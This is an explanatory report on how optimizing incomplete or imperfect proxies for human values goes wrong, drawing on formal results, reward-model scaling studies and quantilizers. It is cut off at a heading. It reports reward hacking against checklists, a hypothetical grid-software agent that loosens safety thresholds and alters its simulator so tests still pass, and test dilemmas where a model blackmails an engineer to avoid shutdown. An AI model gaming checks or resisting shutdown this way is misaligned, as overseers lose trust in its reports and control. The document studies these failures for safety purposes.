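A value model trained on these ratings can be exact for all 81 descriptions. It correctly values a reversible future with a listed total of 8 at 14, but nobody can bring that future about. The optimizer instead finds an irreversible future with the same four levels. The model has no input for reversibility, so it predicts 14 for this future too. The irreversible future is actually worth 8, three points less than the best achievable reversible future, which is worth 11.

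More questions from the same table would not help, because even rating all 81 descriptions would reduce the covering radius to zero only for reversible futures.

A gradual search gives little warning. Suppose the optimizer starts from a reversible future with a listed total of 4 and raises the total one point at a time. The true value goes from 10 to 11, drops to 6, then climbs to 7 and 8. Anyone who started checking after the drop would find that each further step raised the true value.

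An optimizer could also lose value by accident. For totals up to 5, both versions of a future are achievable and get the same score, so the optimizer could choose one worth 5 instead of 11 just because it was listed first.

### Russell's remark on unconstrained variables

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that a system optimizing an objective that depends on only k of n variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He added that the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables, and compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

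*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an Alignment Forum post, argues that the remark is probably true if the optimizer has to push a listed variable to a value that would never occur naturally. A machine told to make as many widgets as possible benefits from controlling the world's widget industry, but one told to make 15 can use ordinary methods. This suggests that modest targets are safer than maximization.

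The post goes on to argue that a modest target can be dangerous too, if the world is unpredictable. Suppose the machine's score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. Its expected score is then

−(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)²

so it benefits from removing anything that makes v vary. In the example of the 81 futures, elections make the outcome vary. Suppose the optimizer has to keep the listed total at 5, and there is a 20% chance that voters will repeal something and lower it to 4. The reversible arrangement has an expected score of −0.2 and the irreversible one has a score of 0, so the optimizer chooses the irreversible one. Its true value is 5, which is worse than the 8 that resulted from maximizing the total.

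### Limited resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses the problem mathematically. In its model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, each with a lower bound. People's true utility U and a cost C both increase with every attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are feasible. The designer gives the optimizer a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes and increases with each one it depends on. The optimizer then moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible.

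Their example is a system that recommends online content. People care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100 because users' attention is limited. The designers put only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, since community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

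The best state has 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, the proxy peaks at about 7.1 each for ad revenue and engagement and zero for the other two, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point. This happens whichever two attributes the designers choose for the proxy.

Theorem 1 states that if the optimizer settles on a state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound there. The proof is short:

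1. Suppose the optimizer has settled on a state where a missing attribute, such as community well-being, is above its lower bound.
2. Lower that attribute slightly. The proxy doesn't change, but the cost falls.
3. Use the savings to raise a listed attribute, such as ad revenue, by a small amount. The new state is still feasible and has a higher proxy score.
4. The original state therefore did not maximize the proxy, so the optimizer would not have settled there.

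Step 2 assumes that every attribute uses up some shared resource. If community well-being used none of it, lowering well-being would free up nothing and the proof would fail. The proof also relies on small changes, whereas reversibility in the example is all or nothing. The same reasoning works there because giving up reversibility allows the listed total to rise by three points, which is a large enough gain.

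Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this result is unsurprising and that the final state may not be bad. Perhaps the missing attributes were not worth the resources they required.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 shows that the outcome must be bad if, for every level of utility u, however low, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact. In this setting, a compact set is one that includes its own boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Changing the world far enough in any direction therefore leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than u. Raising every attribute eventually exhausts the resources, and raising some by lowering others eventually does more harm than good.

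If the condition holds, optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes true utility down to u or lower, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. By compactness, one of the feasible states worth at least u has the highest proxy score, p. From there, the optimizer can lower the missing attribute, raise a listed one and get a score above p. Every feasible state that scores above p is worth less than u, so the optimizer ends up with true utility below u.

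The theorem also shows that if the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy is not guaranteed to produce losses of every size.

The usual reason for the condition to hold is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. If sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute increases, the condition holds under some further assumptions. The optimizer then keeps adding to attributes that people have plenty of, while taking from those that are becoming scarce.

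### Neth's two objections

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining why proxies fail, because it is too weak in one respect and too strong in another.

His main example has two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the resource constraint is

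2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Suppose beauty (y) is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The optimizer reduces y to 0 and raises x to about 4.25. True utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started at (2, 2).

Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. Theorem 2 guarantees a loss only if the missing feature can fall far enough, and here a lower bound of zero prevents that. The table shows what happens with other lower bounds.

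| Lowest possible y | Highest x | Final true utility | Change from (3, 3) | Change from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 0 | +2.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 | −0.83 | +1.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | −1.75 | +0.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 | −2.71 | −0.71 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 | −6.68 | −4.68 |

The constraint keeps x below 4.33 however low y falls. Reducing y from 0 to −5 therefore raises x by less than a tenth of a point, while people lose five points of y. The optimizer still makes this change because its objective increases with x and doesn't include y.

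Neth also objects that the compactness condition rules out every utility function with a lower limit. If no state can be worth less than some minimum, the set of feasible states worth at least that minimum contains every feasible state. Feasibility in this condition depends only on the cost constraint, not on the lower bounds on the attributes, so the set is unbounded and cannot be compact. Yet proxies can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

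Neth illustrates this by replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks all states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. Compactness now fails, but the optimizer still goes to the same corner, and utility still falls from 0.998 at (3, 3) to 0.986. This objection matters for questionnaires because rating scales have a lowest point. If value is whatever people would report on a ten-point scale, Theorem 2 never applies, although an optimizer can still make a future worse by that scale.

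Compactness also doesn't guarantee that maximizing the proxy will miss the best state. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is 2^(x+3) + 2ʸ ≤ 20, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Compactness holds, but increasing x uses so much of the limit of 20 that x is zero in the best state, so maximizing y alone also maximizes true utility.

### Minimal and actual balance

Neth proposes two replacement conditions. One of them, Minimal Balance, requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one missing feature is above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, the optimizer pushes all missing features to their lower bounds, so under Minimal Balance it cannot end in a best state. Neth compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed budget, where Minimal Balance means that a fair agreement gives something to at least one person left out of the negotiations.

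Missing the best possible state may not matter much if the world still improves, so Actual Balance compares the outcome with the starting point. It requires that some missing feature starts above its lower bound, and that every feasible state with this feature at its lower bound is worse than the starting point. Combined with Theorem 1, this means that optimization eventually makes the world worse than it was at the start.

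Minimal Balance holds in the main example from both starting points. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), because no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25. It fails from (2, 2), which is worth only 4. This matches what happened to true utility in each case.

In the reversibility example, the best irreversible future is worth 8. Actual Balance holds if the world starts with a reversible future worth more than that, which means a listed total of 3, 4 or 5. Of the 66 reversible futures that people can achieve, 51 meet this condition. Another 10 are worth exactly 8, and the remaining five are worth less, so giving up reversibility for a total of 8 would be an improvement on them.

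The new conditions also assume less about measurement. Compactness can hold for one utility function and fail for another that ranks every state identically. Actual Balance depends only on the ranking, and Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best. This suits questionnaires, because people can usually say which of two futures is better but not by how much.

However, Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. If every future without some feature is worse than the present, an optimizer that removes the feature clearly does harm. The condition is still useful because it turns a mathematical property into something people can judge. Designers could ask respondents whether any gain in wealth or speed would make up for never being able to change course. But the designers would again have to think of reversibility first.

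Neth also measures the size of the loss. The ideal proxy loss is the value of the best state minus that of the final state, and the actual proxy loss is the value of the starting state minus that of the final state. Starting from (3, 3), the ideal loss is 2.40 and the actual loss is 1.75. In the reversibility example, the ideal loss is 3 points, so it would be worth giving up as many as 3 points to find out what people value and optimize that instead. The designer would have to decide whether to do this without knowing the size of the loss.

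These results describe where optimization ends but not how quickly it gets there, and a proxy can work well for a long time before then.

### Answers graded on an incomplete checklist

Training language models against checklists, or rubrics, provides some evidence that this happens in practice. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. A second model checked each answer against a list of criteria written for that question, and the score was the weighted share of criteria the answer met.

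Some of the improvement came from answers that the checker wrongly credited, but the team separated this problem from flaws in the checklists. Even with a much more accurate checker, strong judges who had the checklist preferred the trained model, while strong judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Many criteria rewarded an answer for mentioning something, which encourages longer answers with more claims and therefore more chances for error. The team's evidence for this explanation is only correlational.

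*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar pattern. As answers covered more of the listed criteria, their appropriateness fell below that of the untrained model, as measured on physicians' criteria that training had not used. Missing criteria cannot fully explain this decline, because changing only how the training combined the criteria affected it. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that proxies can fail badly even when they depend on every attribute.

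Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, observe that the checklist for a single question covers only two to five broad dimensions of quality, because people cannot list everything that matters. To capture the rest, they add a score from a model trained on overall preferences. They first subtract the part of this score that the listed dimensions predict, so that those dimensions are not counted twice. In their chat experiments, this worked better than using either reward alone or simply adding the two.

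A questionnaire designer could do something similar by looking for differences in overall ratings that the listed dimensions do not explain. This would work only if the rated futures differed in the missing dimension. In the example, respondents assumed that all 81 futures were reversible, so the listed dimensions explain the ratings perfectly.

### What decides the harm

The harm from a missing dimension depends on how much people care about it, whether it competes with the listed dimensions, and how far the optimizer can push it. In the reversibility example, changing any one of these gives very different results.

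| Version of the example | Best achievable true value | True value of the optimizer's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Reversibility is worth 2 points instead of 6 | 8 | 8 | none |
| Reversible futures can also reach a listed total of 8 | 14 | 14 or 8 | none or 6 |
| The optimizer cannot make anything irreversible | 11 | 11 | none |

Giving up reversibility gains three points on the listed dimensions, so it does harm only if people value reversibility at more than three points. If they value it at two, the irreversible option is the right choice, and the model picks it by luck.

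If reversibility doesn't compete with anything, optimization favors neither keeping nor removing it, so whether it survives depends on chance or on which futures are easier to bring about. The possible loss is twice as large as in the original example because people could have had reversibility without giving up anything else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model doesn't cover this case because every attribute in it uses resources.

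### A missing dimension that goes along with a listed one

Designers often omit a dimension because a listed one seems to stand in for it. For instance, they might omit reversibility because it usually goes together with elected assemblies. Suppose that respondents assume this link and add the 6 points for reversibility only to futures with elected assemblies. Suppose also that assemblies are the best level of their dimension. The value model then gives assemblies 8 points, 2 for the assemblies themselves and 6 for the reversibility that respondents associate with them.

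A correlation in the existing world protects the missing dimension only if the optimizer can't break it. If assemblies guarantee reversibility, the model leads to the right choice: the optimizer keeps them, the listed total stops at 5, and the result is worth 11. But if the optimizer can set up an assembly that meets and votes without the power to repeal anything, it gets a predicted value of 14 and a true value of 8, as before.

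*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary pattern of behaviour. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true aim is to minimize total travel time, and the proxy is average speed, which is sensible because faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. The cars optimized for average speed blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

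The table gives the true reward (higher is better) in three of the simulations. The restrained versions include a penalty for departing from ordinary behaviour.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Ordinary behaviour | Unrestrained | Best restrained version | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | rewards speed, not short journeys | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
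| Pandemic policy | omits the political cost of some decisions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | puts saving money ahead of health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented the losses in all three cases. In traffic and insulin dosing, it also achieved over 80% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic simulation it achieved only about 20%. These figures somewhat overstate what a designer could expect in practice, because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer who can't measure the true reward would have to guess that strength.

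Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If r is the correlation under ordinary behaviour, and gains are in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here χ² measures how far the new behaviour departs from the ordinary. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of one standard deviation and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the formula no longer rules out a loss. If 1% of ordinary arrangements are irreversible and the optimizer makes every arrangement irreversible, χ² is at least 99, and the proxy would have to improve by about six standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any benefit. If irreversible arrangements never occur in ordinary life, the formula guarantees no benefit however much the proxy improves.

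According to Neth, such correlations disappear because optimization minimizes whatever the proxy leaves out. Theorem 1 requires only that the proxy increases with its own features, so it applies even when people care about x alone and the proxy is y. If x and y compete for resources, the optimizer raises y and pushes x to its lower bound, however closely the two were correlated before.

### Limiting how far the optimizer can push

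One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to keep every missing attribute at its present level. If the proxy correctly values the listed attributes when the missing ones are at those levels, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. In the reversibility example, the optimizer would stop at a listed total of 5 and a true value of 11. This remedy is difficult because someone has to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Researchers have instead tried penalizing any large change to the world, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably. They also study updating the proxy over time.

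Another option is to limit the search. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, some proxy combined with some limited amount of optimization does better than uninformed behaviour, however little information about people's values the proxy is allowed to contain. The theorem does not provide a way to find either the proxy or the right amount of optimization, and a designer who optimizes a little too hard may lose more than the right amount would have gained.

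For an optimizer without such a limit, they calculate how much information about people's values a safe objective needs. Suppose true reward must average at least 0.5, optimizing an arbitrary objective would give about 0.01, and even a capable agent could achieve any particular outcome only one time in a million. Their bound then requires at least 2.3 million bits, whereas nine ratings on a ten-point scale provide at most 30 bits.

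This bound assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, whereas value models rely on similar outcomes having similar values. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which all outcomes within a group have the same value, and the requirement falls if groups are easier to achieve than single outcomes. But the grouping has to be correct, because a designer who puts the reversible and irreversible versions of a future in one group assumes that people value them equally.

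## What happens when every relevant dimension is listed

Suppose the designer also lists reversibility, and no other relevant dimension is missing. The table now has five dimensions and 162 futures, and the questions vary all five dimensions. The value model can distinguish reversible futures from irreversible ones, so the optimizer can no longer give up reversibility without affecting the score. But the model can still be badly wrong about a few futures, or misestimate how much of one thing people would give up for another. Cross and colleagues analyse both problems.

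### One wrong score

In their model, an agent has a proxy g for human values, and its optimizing power k can grow without limit. One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which starts with a probability p(x) for each state of the world x and changes it to

new probability of x = p(x) × e^(k × g(x)) / (sum of the same expression over all states)

As k grows, the probability moves to the states with the highest scores. Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if unlimited optimization reduces human value to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting probabilities and optimization method.

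They give the example of a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one of them turns, and 0 if both turn, because they crash. The proxy has the same values, except that it scores the crash at 1. If all four outcomes start out equally likely, the formula gives these average human values:

| Optimizing power k | Optimizing human values | Optimizing the proxy |
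|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

If the number of states is finite and people regard none of them as perfect, it never takes more than one error in a value model to lead an optimizer to the worst state. The model could be right about the other 161 of the 162 futures. Checking it against new ratings of 50 randomly chosen futures would miss the error 69% of the time.

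Scores cannot exceed 1, so a bad future can at most tie with a perfect one, which makes a catastrophe harder to produce. If people regarded 20 of the 162 futures as perfect and didn't value all the others equally, a catastrophic model would have to be wrong about at least 21. But a tie is not very reassuring, because the optimizer could select either future.

### A spike at the worst future

Many dimensions are scales. If each runs from 0 to 1, the possible futures fill a cube with one direction per dimension. Human values and the proxy are both continuous functions that give each future a score from 0 to 1. The proxy passes the designer's test if, for a future drawn at random from some distribution, the two scores differ by more than α with probability below β.

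Theorem 5.1 shows that however small α and β are, some catastrophic proxy passes. In outline, the proof builds one as follows:

1. Start with human values and trim the extremes slightly, so that no future scores quite 1.
2. At the future people value least, add a narrow spike that rises to 1.
3. Make the spike so thin that the test lands on it with a probability below β.

The proxy is then nearly right almost everywhere, but it is highest at the worst future. The theorem assumes that the test spreads its probability over the cube, with none concentrated on single points.

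Spikes become harder to find as the number of dimensions grows. A spike that extends 0.1 in each direction along every dimension takes up 0.2^d of a d-dimensional unit cube. With four dimensions, the spike fills 0.16% of the cube, and 1,000 random test questions would miss it about 20% of the time. With ten dimensions, it fills about one ten-millionth of the cube, and a million random questions would miss it 90% of the time.

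### The cost of ruling out spikes

The theorem is consistent with the covering guarantee, which limits the model's error to 2Lδ everywhere, because only the guarantee assumes that the model changes by at most L per unit of distance. A spike that rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.1 has a slope of 10, so a limit of L = 1 rules it out.

We measure the distance between two futures by their largest difference on any one dimension. Futures in the cube are at most 1 apart, so L must be at least 1 for values to run from 0 to 1. In the best case, where L = 1, queries with a covering radius of 0.1 limit the error to 0.2 and the optimizer's loss to 0.4. Each query covers a box with sides of 0.2, so covering the cube takes five queries along each dimension, or 5^d in total.

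| Dimensions | Queries for radius 0.1 | Queries for radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 625 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 10 billion |
| 20 | about 95 trillion | 10²⁰ |

A thousand people who each rate 20 futures could cover six dimensions at a radius of 0.1, but not seven. When values are steeper, the same limit on loss requires a smaller radius and more queries. If L is 3, limiting the loss to 0.4 requires a radius of one thirtieth, which takes 50,625 queries for only four dimensions.

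A complete list would also be far longer than ten dimensions. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, mention oxygen as something that people want and that the Earth happens to provide. A questionnaire about political arrangements would leave out the amount of oxygen in the air, though a powerful enough optimizer could change it. The paper measures how catastrophic an outcome is by where it falls between the value of the world if nobody deploys the agent and the value of a world whose state has nothing to do with human preferences. Even the worst of the 162 futures is probably far better than a world of the second kind, because it is still an organized society with breathable air.

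Assumptions about the form of people's values can replace most of the queries. If value is a weighted sum of ten scales, 11 well-chosen exact ratings determine it. Such a model cannot contain a spike, though its weights can still be wrong.

### The right dimensions with the wrong trade-offs

Theorem 6.1 concerns proxies that increase with every attribute people care about but may weight them wrongly. An optimizer with such a proxy ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible states in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. The theorem shows that for every point on this frontier, including the one people value least, some proxy of this kind leads the optimizer there.

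Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. It has accurate data on the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and its objective increases with both. Better ingredients raise satisfaction but leave money for fewer meals. Some objectives of this kind lead the agent to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely, even though people might hope for a compromise.

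As a numerical example, let m be the number of meals, in hundreds, and s the satisfaction score. Suppose neither can be negative, the budget allows any combination with m² + s² ≤ 100, and people value each combination at m + s.

| Proxy | Meals | Satisfaction | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| m + s (correct) | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 2m + s | 8.9 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 5m + s | 9.8 | 2.0 | 11.8 |
| 20m + s | 10.0 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
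| m + s³/1000 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

If the agent gives meals twice the correct weight, people lose only 5% of the value. If it gives them five times the correct weight, it makes things worse for a restaurant that starts with 6 of each, a starting point worth 12.

Listing every dimension limits the damage. The worst state on the restaurant's frontier is worth 10, whereas an empty restaurant with no satisfied customers is worth nothing. Cross and colleagues show that a proxy of this kind can lead to the worst feasible state only if the feasible region includes a state that is better in at least one respect and worse in at least one other than every other state in the region. They consider such regions possible but not very natural.

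In the reversibility example, any model that increases with all five dimensions leads to a future worth at least 8. Giving up reversibility gains 3 listed points, so the optimizer makes the right choice as long as the model's weight on reversibility is above 3. People value reversibility at 6, and if the designer estimates this weight from a single pair of ratings, each with random noise of one point, the estimate falls below 3 only about 2% of the time. Listing the missing dimension and asking about it therefore solves most of the problem in this example.

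A listed dimension also has to measure what the designer intended. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that manages the software for an energy grid. Its objective depends on the number of outages and simulation tests of performance and risk. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so the software still passes. The objective includes risk, but only as measured by a test the agent can alter.

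### How much information a safe objective needs

Their theorem on the information needed for a safe objective gave a minimum of 2.3 million bits in the earlier example. This number is the product of two factors:

information ≥ (bits needed for each outcome) × (1 / chance that a capable agent can achieve a given outcome)

In the example, the first factor is about 2.3 bits and the second is one million. The second is so large because the designer doesn't know in advance what the agent will be able to achieve. Identifying one good outcome is not enough if it has only a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable. The objective has to identify good outcomes among whatever turns out to be possible, which is in effect a plan with about a million fallback options.

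A complete list of dimensions could greatly reduce this requirement. If nothing else matters to people, all futures with the same levels have the same value, so the designer has to distinguish only 162 types of future. If a capable agent could achieve any given type half the time and the other numbers stayed the same, the version of the theorem for groups would require only about 4.7 bits. This is a lower bound, so it doesn't show that five bits would be enough, but it no longer rules out a short questionnaire.

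Marklund and colleagues doubt that grouping helps much in practice. They argue that similar outcomes tend to be either all achievable or all unachievable, so a group is no easier to achieve than one of its members. This is plausible for groups of nearly identical outcomes, but less so for a group as broad as "elected assemblies, equal shares, slow change, mostly in person, reversible", which could come about in many ways.

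### How much more data helps

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the amount of data affects optimization, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices, and then optimized a chatbot's replies against these proxies. Because the gold model could score every reply, they could see when a proxy's score diverged from the true one.

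The gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n selection, which draws n replies and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, the gain in gold score followed

gain = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized replies have moved from the chatbot's original ones. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gain is highest at d = α/2β, and optimizing further reduces it. The team arrived at this formula with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

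More data gave higher gold scores, but Gao and colleagues did not find a simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Nine ratings could still be useful for the additive model of the original 81 futures, because it has only nine unknowns, whereas the proxies had to learn from raw text what made one reply better than another.

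Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a formula that includes the data. In their model, the values of the options are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The designer has M comparisons, and the optimizer can move at most a KL divergence of K from ordinary behaviour. The average gain is then at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

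where p is the chance that any given option is available when the optimizer has to choose. The limit from K applies even with perfect knowledge of people's values. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M options, and the answers provide no information about any others. The optimizer can therefore do no better than to find the best of those 2M.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a suitable choice of comparisons achieves the same rate of growth. With M comparisons, they take about √(2M) options and compare every pair, which gives a complete ranking if the answers are accurate. For example, 1,000 comparisons can rank 44 options.

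The gain grows very slowly with the data. If p = 1, the upper limit is 3.9 standard deviations with 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 with a million. The formula also suggests setting the amount of optimization, K, to roughly ln(pM). A smaller K wastes information, and a larger one risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

For their experiment, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of chatbot replies. On 128 new prompts, each with 8,192 possible replies, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n selection reached for any n they tried. They then checked how closely several formulas matched these peaks. For the smallest proxy with accurate labels, the share of variation that each explained was:

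| Gain grows in line with | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

With accurate labels, the square-root formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation for all three proxies. When the team added noise that changed a third of the labels, it explained about 95% to 96% for the two smaller proxies. This is strong evidence for very slow growth but weaker evidence for the square root, because log M fits almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels.

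The team increased M by adding new prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the number of questions and their variety grew together, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The team also used the gold model to find the best n. A questionnaire designer who doesn't know people's true values would have to guess when to stop, and would probably gain less.

### Whether training produces such errors

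Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but they don't show that such proxies are likely. They acknowledge that the proxy in their spike proof is not particularly natural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to serve people well. There is some evidence that machine-learning models favour simple functions, and a spike at exactly the worst future makes a function more complicated. But we can't derive a probability of catastrophe from this, because a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it.

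Less contrived errors can also be severe. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that is correct except that it gives a small reward for reaching an instrumental goal, something valuable only as a step towards something else. Suppose the agent earns 100 points for achieving the real goal but can do so only once every 50 steps, an average of 2 points per step. If the proxy gives 5 points for every step spent at the instrumental goal, the agent stays there and never achieves the real one. People could easily cause this error by giving a good rating to a society that is preparing for something better.

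The results from Gao and colleagues fall between these extremes. Ordinary training produced proxies with errors that optimization could exploit, but the gold score declined gradually rather than dropping suddenly to the worst possible value.

A more optimistic reply is that trained models generalize, so they don't need an example near every case. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on when this happens. The researchers wanted Anthropic's model Claude to stop misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They tried training it on similar dilemmas, and also on conversations in which it advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. The table gives the average misbehaviour rate on three tests for versions of Claude Sonnet 4.

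| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well and reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Thousands of examples close to the test had little effect when they showed only the right behaviour. Adding reasons helped much more. The advice conversations were less like the test, but they worked as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas with about a twenty-eighth of the text. Their quality also mattered. Misbehaviour was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's statement of its values.

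Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall result on an older version of those audits. Dense coverage of one kind of situation therefore did little to improve behaviour in others, while examples that explained the underlying principles also helped in unfamiliar cases.

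This suggests asking people why they gave a rating, because a reason, unlike a rating, can apply to many futures. But the study trained an AI to behave well, using examples Claude wrote. It did not train a value model on people's ratings or let an optimizer search for the model's mistakes. Kutasov and colleagues also note that their tests cover a finite set of failures and cannot rule out others.

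### Optimizing less

If some errors are bound to remain, the designer can limit the search instead of adding more questions, though *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports doing both. It shows that the gap between optimizing the true reward and optimizing a proxy grows exponentially with the proxy's error, and as the penalty for departing from ordinary behaviour weakens. Averaging many proxies closes the gap if their errors are unbiased. That is unlikely for value models trained on the same nine answers, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

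Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from, say, the top 10% instead of taking the best one.

Sampling from the top 10% of actions makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was under the ordinary distribution. If harm is never negative, the expected harm is also at most ten times the ordinary level. For the top 1%, the factor is 100. Taylor proves that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of guarantee.

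Quantilizers protect especially well against thin spikes. Suppose the ordinary distribution is uniform over the cube. With four dimensions, the spike above takes up 0.16% of the cube, so a quantilizer that uses the top 10% lands on it at most 1.6% of the time. With ten dimensions, that limit falls to about one in a million. Each additional dimension cuts the limit to a fifth, although a cover then needs five times as many points.

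The tradeoff is a smaller gain than choosing the single best option would give. If the proxy is accurate and values are normally distributed, the top 10% of options average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean and the top 1% average 2.7. The best of a million options would be about 4.9 above it.

The advice to optimize harder as data accumulates also conflicts with the quantilizer's limit on harm. Picking from the top fraction q of options uses a KL divergence of ln(1/q), so with p = 1, the formula from Aouad and colleagues gives roughly the top 0.1% after 1,000 comparisons. This may be right for the average gain, but the quantilizer's guarantee then allows up to 1,000 times the ordinary level of harm.

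A quantilizer is also only as safe as the ordinary distribution it samples from. Suppose 1% of ordinary arrangements are irreversible and the value model doesn't penalize this. Picking from the top 10% makes an irreversible arrangement at most 10% likely, but picking from the top 1% could make it certain. If 10% of ordinary arrangements are irreversible, even picking from the top 10% could produce one every time.

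Limiting how far a method can change behaviour does not help if even small changes make the outcome worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* includes an example in which the proxy's main error lies close to ordinary behaviour. Even a method limited in this way reduced the true reward from 0.31 to 0.04, while the proxy's score reached 0.87.

MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions often have very high or very low value. Repetition weakens the guarantee because each choice from the top 10% can make a harmful action ten times as likely, and these factors multiply. Six such choices in a row could make a particular harmful sequence a million times as likely. Reorganizing a society takes many decisions, so the designer would have to apply the limit to the whole plan instead of to each step.

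## Searching for the questions a fixed design missed

So far the designer has chosen every question without looking at the value model's mistakes. The alternative is to train a model on the first answers, search for futures where it may be wrong, ask people about those futures and retrain. This takes several rounds, so it doesn't suit a printed questionnaire, but it focuses the questions on futures that an optimizer might pick.

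### ReQueST

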